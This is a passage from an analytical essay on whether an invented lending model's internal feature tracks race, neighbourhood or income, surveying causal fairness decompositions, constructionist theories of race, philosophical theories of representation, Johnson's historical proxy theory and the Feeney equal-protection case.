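In this framework, a proxy is any variable downstream of race "that we choose to label as a proxy". Auditors intervene on the proxy, for example by changing the name on an application, because nobody can assign race in an experiment.

If the auditor labels the signal a proxy, the lender's model fails the test, because the refusal rate is 56% when everyone has the signal and 24% when no one does. If she labels district a proxy, the model fails by the same margin, provided moving people to another district wouldn't change their incomes. If she instead labels district and income resolving variables, she accepts the paths through them, and only the path through the signal counts against the lender.

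Deleting a proxy from the inputs may not be enough to pass the test. Suppose a proxy P raises another input, X, by β for each unit of P. A linear model that uses X alone will still respond to P. To cancel this influence, the model has to use X − βP, which requires the proxy as an input. The engineer also needs to know β, and an ordinary regression of X on P will generally misestimate it if race influences both X and P.

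Even without the signal, the lender would have to decide how to treat neighbourhood. Suppose race influences where people live and what they earn, and the lender refuses anyone who lives in district D or has a low income, and so approves 20% of group B and 60% of other applicants. An auditor who accepts both paths will find no discrimination. One who accepts neither will count the whole 40-point gap as racial discrimination, and one who accepts only the path through income will count part of it. The lender might argue that district predicts a house's resale value. A refused applicant might answer that her family lives in D because landlords elsewhere turned them away, and that the lender is adding to the harm. They could agree on the causal graph and still disagree about whether the path through district is acceptable.

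### Splitting the gap

Plečko and Bareinboim divide a disparity into parts and leave the judgement about each part until later. They sort the variables into mediators, which race may influence, and confounders, which are linked to race without being its effects. For group membership A (1 for members of group B, 0 for everyone else), refusal Y and mediators W, the parts are

- direct: P(Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0) − P(Y(0) | A = 0)
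- indirect: P(Y(1) | A = 0) − P(Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0)
- spurious: P(Y(1) | A = 1) − P(Y(1) | A = 0)

With the signs arranged this way, they add up to the gap in refusal rates.

Suppose race influences both district and income, and there are no confounders. Giving the signal to the 600 people outside group B would raise their refusal rate from 13.3% to 40%, so the direct part is 26.7 points. This is less than the 32 points above because it leaves out the members of group B. Also giving them group B's mix of districts and incomes would raise the rate to 80%, so the indirect part is 40 points. If the auditor made the changes in the opposite order, the new districts and incomes would raise the rate from 13.3% to 40% and the signal would raise it from 40% to 80%, so the direct part would be 40 points and the indirect part 26.7. The order matters because F requires two traits together. Plečko and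 Bareinboim acknowledge that the division is not unique and recommend averaging the two orders, which gives 33.3 points for each part.

The division also depends on whether district is a mediator or a confounder, and researchers disagree about how to classify variables like it. In an example about policing, Kusner and colleagues draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood because housing is segregated. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, meaning that race does not influence it. The table shows the averaged results for F under three assumptions about how the traits became linked.

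| Assumption about race | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influences district and income | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Influences income, but only shares a cause with district | 36.1 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| Only shares causes with district and income | 26.7 | 0 | 40.0 |

All three rows use the same model and the same 1,000 files, and each row adds up to the 66.7-point gap, apart from rounding. The direct part is always above zero because the model takes the signal as an input. The rest of the gap is an effect of race in the top row, but none of it is in the bottom row.

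If race and district are linked only by a shared cause, redlining can be counterfactually fair. A lender could refuse everyone in D, since changing an applicant's race would not change her address. It would refuse 60% of group B and 26.7% of everyone else. Kusner and colleagues would say that the list of protected attributes should also include the causes of race that appear in the graph, such as a mother's race. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that this would require measuring all of those causes, which is rarely possible. Their method reports the spurious part of the disparity and lets the auditor object to it.

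To reach a verdict, the auditor must also supply a "business necessity set", a list of the variables whose use the business can justify. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires the effect along any path outside this set to be zero. The lender may rely on district if it is in the set, but the method does not determine whether it belongs there.

### Why the same data fit several graphs

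Data from more applicants would not help the auditor choose a row of the table. Kilbertus and colleagues proved more generally that, even if everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no test based only on the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features, the outcome and the prediction can always detect unresolved discrimination. Their proof constructs two graphs that produce identical data. The attribute reaches the best possible predictor only through the resolving variable in one graph, but also by a path that nobody has accepted in the other. The construction violates a common assumption called faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise from exact cancellation. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such violations occur naturally in the design of predictors.

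Even the correct graph may not be enough to determine whether a decision is counterfactually fair. Plečko and Bareinboim give the start-up from their salary example a second set of equations that fits the same graph and data. Under the original equations, a man who performs unusually well for a man would also have performed unusually well for a woman if he had been one. Under the new equations, he would have performed unusually badly. The salaries are counterfactually fair only under the original equations. No one can observe the same employee as both a man and a woman, so no data can show which equations are right. Kusner and colleagues concede that assumptions of this kind are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable.

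McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the same point about science in general. What scientists measure is usually a proxy for some hidden driver, and many combinations of drivers and measurement processes produce the same data, forming an equivalence class. McCormick proves that the ambiguity remains even in an easy case, where each group of measurements depends on only one driver and records it without loss. Any one-to-one recoding of a driver fits equally well, and so does swapping the drivers' labels if nothing in the data fixes them. In the nineteenth century, for example, foul smells did predict disease, which fit the theory that bad air caused it, and counting more cases would not have shown that germs were the cause.

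McCormick calls a question identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. By this standard, the number of decisions that depend on the signal alone is identified, because it is 320 in every row of the table. The part of the gap that race causes is not identified, because it is the whole 66.7 points if race influences district and income, 50 if it influences only income, and 26.7 if it influences neither. An auditor could report this range, although other graphs might widen it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) similarly bounds the effect of race on a recidivism score instead of giving a single estimate.

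New kinds of evidence can narrow the range. McCormick recommends interventions, data from different environments and new measurements. For the lender, a useful study might send landlords in several districts matched enquiries from people of different races. If landlords outside D turned away members of group B more often, that would support an arrow from race to district, but it would not show whether the lender is allowed to rely on district.

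### What causal constraints can cost

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) argues that even an auditor who knew the right graph might regret enforcing these definitions. It shows that policies that satisfy them are typically Pareto dominated, meaning some other policy would do at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. In college admissions, the goals might be graduation rates and diversity. In one example, the college knows each applicant's age, which has no causal connection to race. Path-specific fairness would force it to admit students by age alone, whatever their race or test scores. The paper describes this as a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics.

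The result about age depends on conditions that the paper calls relatively mild but not universal. It does not cover some versions of path-specific fairness, including Nabi and Shpitser's, although policies that satisfy those versions are still typically dominated.

Researchers also dispute whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, the requirement that groups have equal approval rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that they are basically the same. For the lender, the answer depends on the causal graph. If race influences district and income and there are no confounders, every counterfactually fair rule approves equal shares of both groups. If race only shares a cause with district, refusing everyone in D is counterfactually fair and leaves an approval gap of 33.3 points. Equal approval rates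 do not guarantee counterfactual fairness either, since a model could favour some members of a group because of their race and penalise others for the same reason.

A defender of causal constraints can argue that anti-discrimination law was never meant to produce the most efficient decisions, and that a ban on using race is worth some loss of accuracy. This is a good answer when the only loss is accuracy, as in the law-school predictions, but it is less convincing when another policy would both admit more students from the disadvantaged group and raise the graduation rate.

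## The objection that race and sex are not separable from their proxies

The causal accounts differ on which arrows belong between race and district, but they all represent the two as separate nodes. Some philosophers and sociologists reject this separation because they think that where people live, and how others treat them, is part of what race is. If they are right, an auditor's question about whether F tracks race or neighbourhood is badly posed.

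### Causes and constituents

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, uses a wine glass that breaks when a spoon hits it to illustrate the distinction behind this view, between causing something and constituting it. The blow caused the break; it came first, and the glass existed independently of the blow. The glass also broke because it was fragile, but its fragility consists in the arrangement of its molecules and is not an earlier event, so nobody could keep that arrangement and remove the fragility.

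Causal graphs cannot represent one feature as partly constituting another. Each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, and analysts can calculate direct and indirect effects only if they can disrupt one mechanism while the others keep working, a property called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, test this property on a graph that links the node "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility, attendance at Sunday Mass, and other beliefs and practices. If the graph were modular, every Catholic could swap Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. That is absurd, because the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

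Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about sex in the Berkeley admissions case. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social status. The usual graph instead has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a bodily trait that happened to steer women away from mathematics. Anyone who, like Chiappa and Gillam, accepts the path through department and objects only to the direct path has reduced sex to a physical trait before the analysis begins.

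### The argument in steps

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, call this the modularity problem and set it out as an argument against causal models of discrimination. Adapted to F, the argument is:

1. "Race or neighbourhood?" has an answer only if we can vary each, at least in thought, while the other stays what it is.
2. Race is a social category, not a biological kind.
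3. Where the members of a racial group live is part of what makes up that category.
4. If one thing is part of what makes up another, we cannot vary either while the other stays what it is.
5. So "race or neighbourhood?" has no answer.

Kohler-Hausmann supports the second premise with an imaginary island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could ask whether people would still step aside if a Royal put down the stick and took off the cape. She might get the right answer and still misunderstand the island, because the islanders are responding to rank, and the stick matters only as a sign of it. An employer might dislike freckles, but freckles don't signify social rank, and Kohler-Hausmann sees no reason for constitutions and federal agencies to address them.

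The third premise is more controversial. Mossé and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" constructionists about race. Thin constructionists hold that social processes gave racial categories their significance, but that a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. Thick constructionists hold that social facts also partly constitute a person's race. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes employment, insurance and housing conditions, while Charles Mills lists seven criteria, among them ancestry, culture and self-identification. A thin constructionist can accept the second premise, reject the third, and still ask whether F tracks race or neighbourhood.

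The thick version seems to imply that people could change their race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues answer that race has so many constituents that changing one need not change a person's race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars find race inconceivable without racial hierarchy, while others think egalitarian race relations are possible. Even if races could exist on equal terms, bad housing might still be part of what race is in a segregated city.

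Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, applies the thick version to algorithms. Hu argues that belonging to a race means occupying a social position. People occupy that position on the basis of particular bodily traits, and a certain set of statistical regularities describes it. On this view, some of the correlations between race and housing constitute race as well as indicating it, so an algorithm that acts on those correlations is acting on race. Hu presents this as a principled account of when using a correlated factor amounts to using race.

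### Purging race from the data

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, raises a similar objection to a technique meant to "purge" race from a model's inputs. In a simple version, an engineer uses data on race to remove from each input whatever race predicts. In the lender's files, 60% of group B and 26.7% of everyone else live in district D. The engineer could code living in D as 1 and living elsewhere as 0, then subtract the average for the applicant's group. Residents of D would score 0.40 if they belonged to group B and 0.73 if they didn't, and the average score in both groups would be zero. The adjusted score is supposed to keep the information about district but not the information about race.

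The article objects that separating race from its proxies presupposes a race variable free of the traits historically used to assign race. The race column records how an institution classified people, or how they classified themselves, and such classifications have long relied on what we now call proxies. In 1923, when the US Supreme Court considered whether an immigrant from India was white, the question before it mentioned his caste, ancestry and birthplace. According to the article, we can call a model purged of proxies colour-blind only if we ignore how such traits helped make race what it is. Deciding which traits are proxies is a political judgement that developers now make, often by intuition.

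However, using a trait to assign people to a category doesn't make the trait part of the category. Doctors diagnose measles from a rash, but the rash isn't the disease. The article's argument depends on the stronger claim that the judges had no independent fact about race to discover, so their decisions helped to create the category. That is plausible for whiteness in the immigration law of the 1920s, but less obvious for a borrower who ticks a box today. The objection also doesn't change the fact that the purged scores have the same average in both groups, which a lender might want whatever race turns out to be.

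### Varying the signal

Kohler-Hausmann's main target is what she calls the counterfactual causal model, which says that a decision is discriminatory if it would have been different had only the person's race been different. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin defended a version of this model in 2011. Researchers vary the race that the decision-maker perceives, for instance by changing the name on an application, so they don't have to change the applicant's race. Everything that happened before the decision-maker saw the name counts as background. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this focus on perceived race as the predominant view in causal inference.

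Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2022), finds this proposal inadequate. Mossé and colleagues summarise his alternative as the view that racial discrimination occurs if signals of race cause worse treatment. One advantage of this view is that researchers can control signals but not what people perceive. He also points out that we can estimate the effects of smoking even though regulations stop researchers from making people smoke, so the practical impossibility of changing someone's race is not a decisive objection.

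Varying the signal works well in the lender's case, because the auditor can find the 320 decisions that depend on the signal without a theory of race. If the lender refused a woman because of her name, her complaint should be valid under any plausible theory of race.

Kohler-Hausmann answers that changing the signal also changes the meaning of everything else in the application. Because American schools are segregated and unequal, an employer may read the same high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's CV and a white applicant's. A man and a woman who wear the same skirt to an interview differ in more than their sex. Such experiments therefore don't isolate race, but Kohler-Hausmann thinks they can still provide good evidence of discrimination, because most of us already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment. She defines discrimination as conduct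 that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way, so recognising it requires both knowledge of the category and a moral view.

Feature F is rather like the employer who reads the diploma differently. F fires only when two traits are present, so the effect of an address in D depends on the signal. The experiment is still informative, because the auditor can say exactly how the signal changes the weight of an address. The count of 320 is correct whether or not we call it the effect of race alone.

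Varying the signal of race is less helpful if the lender deletes that signal and refuses everyone with an address in D. The test then finds nothing unless the auditor treats the address itself as a signal of race, and if she does, she has to explain why it signals race rather than wealth.

Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, suggests measuring how people interpret such traits. In Rose's model, decision-makers use observable characteristics to interpret who belongs to which racial category, and they discriminate when they act on the social identity they perceive. Researchers could ask human loan officers what race they take an applicant to be. The closest equivalent for the lender's model would be an internal feature that represents race, but the auditor was trying to find out whether F is such a feature.

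### Varying one element at a time

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that researchers treat race as a "bundle of sticks". In Kohler-Hausmann's description, researchers choose an element of race that is relevant to their question and that they can manipulate, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. Mossé and colleagues take the proposal to imply that racial discrimination occurs if any of race's constituents causes worse treatment. The proposal accepts that race is partly made up of things like neighbourhood, but holds that researchers can still vary them separately.

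Kohler-Hausmann objects that treating race as a bundle of separable elements assumes the other elements would keep their causal powers when one changes. Diamond and graphite are both made of carbon atoms but have different properties because the atoms are arranged differently. She thinks the effects of race similarly depend on how its elements fit together.

I think much of this disagreement is about scale.

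If nobody from group B had ever lived in D, an address there would mean something different, and lenders might treat it differently. But changing the address on one application doesn't change what an address in D means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can vary a constitutive feature for one individual, as when we describe a Catholic who never goes to Mass. They object that causal graphs are meant to describe general relations between social categories. That objection matters to a researcher who wants to know what race does in American society. An auditor is asking only how one model treats one application, and changing one element at a time seems a legitimate way to find out.

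F is a harder case for the bundle proposal because the lender's decisions depend equally on the signal, the district and the income. If all three belong to the bundle, the lender discriminates by race in three ways, and almost any lender that considers income discriminates in at least one. Someone has to decide which elements belong in the bundle, or which of them a lender may use, because no experiment on the model can settle either question.

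### Race as a higher-level cause

Mossé and colleagues agree that race can't vary independently of its constituents, but they argue that it can still be a cause. They compare it to colour. A bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object. We can't change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade, yet its redness causes the pecking. The problem arises only if we put colour and shade in the same causal model, as though one might cause the other.

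They therefore put race in a high-level model and its constituent traits in a low-level one. An "alignment" connects the two by assigning combinations of low-level traits to races. The alignment must be causally consistent, so intervening on the low-level traits and then translating the result into high-level terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then applying it to race. In the bird example, scarlet must have the same effect as crimson.

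"Group B" fails this test in the lender's model. Members of the group can have both of the other traits, either one or neither, and the model approves only those with neither. The effect of making someone a member of group B therefore depends on their other traits. Mossé and colleagues also allow approximate consistency, where almost all low-level effects are close to their average. But the average refusal rate in group B is 80%, and the rate for each combination of traits is 0% or 100%. "District D" and "low income" fail in the same way.

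The colour comparison answers the claim that a social category can't cause a refusal. It is less helpful for deciding whether race or neighbourhood caused the refusal, because if neighbourhood is a constituent of race, the two are no more competing explanations than red and crimson are. Mossé and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing an alignment can involve normative judgements, and that different choices lead to different verdicts on whether discrimination has occurred.

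### What the objection means for F

If the thick constructionists are right, all three readings of F may be partly correct. The signal marks people as members of group B, while living in D and having a low income are part of the social position that members tend to occupy. The rule "at least two of the three traits" then starts to look like a crude description of that position, rather than evidence that F is about none of the traits. It is too crude to meet Hu's definition, which requires particular bodily traits, because F fires for 80 people outside group B.

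An auditor who reports "income, not race" or "race, not income" therefore assumes that income is not part of what race is. Nothing she measured inside the model supports that assumption.

The definition of race also changes the size of its measured effect. If race is only what the signal conveys, its effect on refusals is the signal's effect of 32 points. If race includes district and income, the natural comparison is between the two groups as they are. The whole gap of 66.7 points then counts as the effect of race, and dividing it into direct and indirect parts no longer makes sense.

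Thick constructionists still need to say which correlations constitute race and which merely accompany it. In the car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, members of one racial group prefer red cars. Taylor's list of employment, insurance and housing conditions suggests that this preference is not part of their race, but Mills's list includes culture, so the preference might be part of it. Kohler-Hausmann deliberately leaves open both what constitutes each category and what fairness requires once we know. An auditor who adopts her approach would have to defend answers to both questions before reaching a verdict on F.

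Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, propose judging an algorithm by whether its use perpetuates or mitigates existing racial stratification. An auditor could apply this test without choosing a label for F. But she would need to know what happens to members of group B after the lender refuses them, such as whether they can still buy homes outside D. The 1,000 files don't include that information. A refused applicant would also not learn from this test whether the lender had refused her because of her race.

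## Proxies defined by what a feature represents

An applicant who asks whether a lender refused her because of her race seems to be asking about the lender's reasons. If a loan officer had made the decision, we would want to know what he was thinking about. The representational account extends this idea to models. On this account, the lender's model uses race if the internal feature behind its decision represents race, and a correlation with race is not enough. The account therefore needs a theory of what makes a pattern of numbers represent one thing rather than another.

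### Vehicle and content

On a paper map, the vehicle of the representation is a pattern of ink and its content is a layout of streets. Williams and colleagues point out that this distinction separates the question of which parts of a model carry content from the question of what content they carry. The lender's auditor has answered the first question, because every decision follows F, but hasn't established what F represents.

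Engineers often use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can work with. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage but object when researchers use similarities between such encodings to make claims about what models represent, because those claims need an account of what determines a representation's content. An auditor who reports that a model "represents race" also needs such an account.

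### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor described the main difficulty in 1987. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. We might say the state is about dogs because dogs cause it, but they do so through reflected light and an image on the retina, so the state varies with those as well. In poor light, a horse might also cause it. We want to say the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about "dogs, or horses in poor light", and the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

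F's rule is itself a disjunction, satisfied by at least two of group B, district D and low income. To say that F represents group B instead, we need a reason to count F's output as a mistake for the 160 people where it doesn't match group B membership. Philosophers have looked for such a reason in the information a state carries, the function it has acquired, and how the rest of the system uses it.

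### Information

F carries 0.342 bits of information about each of the three traits, but 0.971 bits, the maximum possible, about whether an applicant has at least two of them. If every feature represented whatever it carried the most information about, the best description of a feature would always be an exact statement of when it fires, and no feature could misrepresent anything.

The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion of information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, he held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. F's firing cannot carry the information that an applicant belongs to group B, because one in five of the people for whom it fires do not. It does carry the information that she has at least two of the traits, and that she lives in D or has a low income, since both are true of all 400. The stricter notion therefore still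 leaves several candidates, none of which is among the engineers' three labels. Dretske allowed that a state can represent something as so without carrying the information that it is so, since otherwise misrepresentation would be impossible.

Correlation is an even weaker guide in large models. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activity and a given property grows with the model's size. An auditor who searches a large model for the feature that best matches race is therefore more likely to find a coincidental match.

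### The function acquired in training

Dretske and the philosopher Ruth Millikan tied content to function. On this approach, a state represents the condition it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because indicating the condition led to successful behaviour in the past. A state can therefore be wrong, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm whose function is to indicate fire.

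In Millikan's theory, the relevant past is mainly evolutionary. Lending models did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea's later version allows learning and design to create functions too. We would have to ask why training produced F, and the answer depends on who defaulted in the lender's old records. The first two rows of the table use default rates from the earlier discussion of Prince and Schwarcz. In the third row, the base default rate is 5% and each trait adds 5 percentage points.

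| Defaults in the training records | What F would be about | F's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in group B, 5% elsewhere | Group B | 160 |
| 15% with at least two traits, 5% with fewer | At least two traits | 0 |
| 5%, plus 5 points for each trait | High risk of default | 0 |

If membership in group B determines the default rate, F was useful in training only because it picked out members of group B. Its function is then to indicate group B, and its 160 mistakes are real mistakes about membership. However, this is the least likely history for this model, because the inputs included an error-free signal of group B, and training that worked well would have used that signal alone. The signal would have divided people into groups with default rates of 15% and 5%, while F divides them into groups with rates of 13% and 6.3%.

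The third row is a more natural explanation of F. Applicants with two traits default at a rate of 15% and those with one at 10%, so a lender that refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 12% refuses exactly the people for whom F fires. The three traits contribute equally, and F's function gives us no reason to prefer any of the three labels.

A theory based on function has one advantage over Prince and Schwarcz's definition, which relies on similar facts. Under this theory, the training records determine what F represents, so F's content stays the same when the lender uses the model in a city with different patterns of default.

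But engineers train lending models to predict default, so on this theory many of the features that matter most will represent risk. That can't be enough to clear the lender, since a loan officer who rejects members of group B because he believes they are bad risks is also thinking about risk, and he is plainly using race. The lender's model does something similar at an earlier step, where it takes the signal of group B as an input to F. An auditor who asked only what F represents would miss that input.

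Theories that make content depend on history also face a well-known counterexample. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would behave just like the original, but its states would have no history and so, on the classical theories, no content. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no content when it was created, but thinks they would gain content as it learned from feedback.

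Like Swampman, a network whose random starting values happened to compute F would have no history of learning to explain why it does so. Feedback would be of limited help, because the lender gets none about the applicants it refuses.

### Use by the rest of the model

Shea also emphasises the parts of a system that read a state and act on it. *Representation in large language models* builds use into four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something:

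- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances would not disrupt.
- The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

The paper's example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but its owner does nothing related to that ink. The map therefore represents the streets, not the ink.

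The lender's refusals, by contrast, are related to all three traits. F carries information about group B, and it causes refusals that fall mostly on members of group B. F fires for 320 members of the group. Of these, 160 have all three traits, so the lender would still refuse them if they moved out of D, or if they earned more. The other 160 have only one of the other two traits, and the lender would approve them if they lost it. The numbers are the same for residents of D and for people with low incomes. F represents all three traits if this behaviour is robust enough to such changes, and none of them otherwise.

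Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* relates content to a particular task. The lender's model has only one task, but a second could give a reason to choose between the labels "district D" and "group B". Suppose the lender added a component that sent applicants to the branch in district D if F fired and to another branch if it didn't. The component would misdirect the 160 people on whom the label "district D" fails, which would be a reason to call those cases mistakes and to prefer that label. If the component instead used F to decide which letters to write in group B's language, its errors would be a reason to prefer "group B".

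Landau and Keren consider research on a model's mechanisms essential because it can identify which components use a feature and what they use it for. But in the lender's model, F leads only to a refusal, which fits no label better than another.

Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories, in which content depends on a match between the structure of the internal activity and the structure of something outside. *Representation in large language models* describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that shows what such a match might involve. They gave a language model 60 colour codes with their names and asked it to name new codes. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the pairings, so that the names were wrong but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when they shuffled the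 pairings at random.

This is good evidence that the model used the relations among colours. But the rotated names fitted those relations as well as the true ones did, so the 60 examples had to determine which names to use. F has even less structure, since it is either firing or silent, and that structure matches any yes-or-no property.

### Choosing the vehicle

Someone has to choose the vehicle before a theory of content can be applied. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle, in several formats. Williams and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders find fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones depending on the researchers' settings, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition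 by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the model does.

The choice of split could determine what the auditor reports. Someone could split F into one feature for members of group B who have at least one other trait (320 people) and another for poor residents of D who are not in B (80 people). An auditor would probably label the larger feature "race" because it fires only for members of B. But someone could also split F into one feature for residents of D who have at least one other trait (also 320 people) and another for poor members of B who live elsewhere. Both splits reproduce F perfectly, and so does a third based on income.

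*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) considers whether a word's meaning is composed of autoencoder features and concludes that this is not currently plausible. It defends a holistic picture, in which a word's meaning depends on its relations to the rest of the language. If lending models work in a similar way, no label that describes F in isolation will be correct.

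### Johnson's historical theory

The theories above are meant to apply to representations of any kind. Gabbrielle Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) offers a theory of proxies in particular. Its subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses "intentional" in two senses. A decision-maker need not choose a proxy deliberately, but a proxy is about something, which is what philosophers mean by "intentional".

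Johnson holds that history determines what a proxy represents. In the definition that Hellman quotes, a feature is a proxy for a protected class if the decision-maker's use of it picks out the people it does "in virtue of a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against members of that class. Johnson calls this the Pure Explanatory Theory of Proxy Content, "pure" because it doesn't require the feature to correlate with the protected attribute today. Johnson considers the focus on correlation a "red herring". Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a similar account that did require a correlation.

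Suppose lenders stopped serving district D decades ago to avoid group B, and the lack of credit left the district poor. People from other groups have since moved in, and group B now makes up 40% of D's residents, the same as its share of all applicants. A model that refused everyone in D would refuse the same share of group B as of other applicants, so every statistical measure of association would be zero. On Johnson's theory, living in D would still be a proxy for group B, because discrimination explains why the model picks out the district.

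The chain starts with acts of discrimination, not with the applicant's race. If race and district are correlated only because they share a cause, redlining is counterfactually fair. It can still be wrong under this theory, because past discrimination may explain why lenders avoid the district.

Hellman thinks that, under historical accounts like Johnson's, the postcode in a redlining case is plausibly a proxy for race. Tschantz's sickle-cell test is not a proxy for race, because it picks people out by their genes. Hellman argues that a historical account probably also fails to count membership of a Facebook support group, a less direct sign of a condition, as a proxy for genetic information, since people with an inherited disease might seek each other's company even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

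In Prince and Schwarcz's version of that example, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing. If discrimination explains the poor access, then on Johnson's theory membership in the group could be a proxy for race but not for genetic information, which is the reverse of what Prince and Schwarcz concluded.

### Hellman's objection to the method

Johnson's theory is supposed to be descriptive, identifying when a trait is "meaningfully about" a protected attribute, whether or not using the trait is wrong. But she develops it by considering cases, and she assumes that if a case feels "morally dubious", its proxy must have a robust explanatory connection to a protected class. She defends this as a useful but fallible heuristic, because our intuitions are strongest in such cases. Hellman objects that these intuitions are probably about whether the law should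 treat the trait as if it were race. A theory that fits them may be capturing that normative judgement.

Johnson could reply that the evidence for a relation need not be part of the relation. Doctors look for a fracture by asking where it hurts, but a fracture is a break in a bone, whether or not it hurts. Similarly, moral unease might lead us to cases in which past discrimination explains a decision, and a historian could confirm the explanation without sharing the unease. The definition contains the word "discrimination", but Hellman accepts that the word has a purely descriptive sense, meaning treating people differently, or worse, because of a trait.

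That defends Johnson's definition well, but it does less to support her reasons for choosing it. Charging people more because they joined a support group also feels dubious, and her theory probably doesn't count membership as a proxy for genetic information. She could say that this intuition is about privacy, or about the unfairness of making people pay for bad luck. But a supporter of Prince and Schwarcz could explain away redlining just as easily, by saying that its disparate impact is what troubles us. To choose between the two definitions, we would need a reason to trust one intuition more than the other. Hellman complains that we have no criterion for choosing a descriptive concept of a proxy, which is partly why she prefers to treat "proxy" as a normative label.

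### The history of district D

To apply Johnson's theory to F, an auditor would have to study the city as well as the model. Suppose landlords elsewhere turned away members of group B, and banks then refused to lend in D, which made the district poorer. Discrimination would then help explain why F picks out many of the people it does. These people might include some of the 80 poor residents of D outside group B, if they are poor because the banks avoided their neighbours.

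Suppose instead that a factory recruited workers from group B, housed them in D and later closed. If nobody discriminated against them, neither district nor income is a proxy for group B, although the model still takes the signal of group B as input. The lender's 1,000 files could be the same in both histories.

In a third history, D was once the only district open to another group, C, whose members have all since left. If their exclusion from the rest of the city still explains why D is poor, F could be a proxy for C even though no applicant belongs to that group.

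Johnson's theory therefore doesn't determine which of the three readings of F to adopt. F could track neighbourhood and still be a proxy for race because of the neighbourhood's history. This would help an auditor who can't single out one reading, since old lending records and property deeds may be easier to interpret than a model's internal activity.

But most real districts will have had both the landlords and the factory, and the definition that Hellman quotes doesn't specify how much of the explanation must come from discrimination. If any contribution is enough, low income will be a proxy for race in almost every segregated city. If discrimination has to be the main cause, the auditor must estimate how much of D's poverty is due to the landlords and the banks. That estimate requires a causal model of race, housing and income, and she will face the same disagreements about which arrows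 to draw.

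## What United States law asks

Like a refusal to lend in district D, a former Massachusetts hiring rule was neutral in its wording, but its effects depended on earlier discrimination. The rule placed every veteran who passed a civil service exam ahead of every non-veteran who passed, whatever their scores. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because the armed forces had long restricted the number of women who could enlist. Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, earned the third-highest score on a 1973 exam but ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. She argued that the rule discriminated against women, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979).

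### "Because of" and "in spite of"

In Feeney, the Court applied the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which restricts governments and not private lenders. But the Court's idea of discriminatory purpose also influences how judges and regulators think about intent in private companies.

The Court first asked whether the rule was a covert classification by sex. If no neutral explanation had been plausible, the unequal effect alone would have shown that it was. But many men weren't veterans either. Justice Stevens counted 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women whom the rule disadvantaged, so 39% of them were men. By comparison, only 20% of the applicants refused by the invented lender are outside group B. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the absolute number of men couldn't settle the matter, since 47% of Massachusetts men over 18 were veterans and only 0.8% of women were.

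The Court then asked whether the legislature had meant to disadvantage women. Legislators must have known that most veterans were men, but the Court held that this knowledge was not enough to show a discriminatory purpose. Such a purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effects on a group. Foreseeable harm can support an inference of purpose, but the Court called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". Marshall would have made the state prove that sex had played no part.

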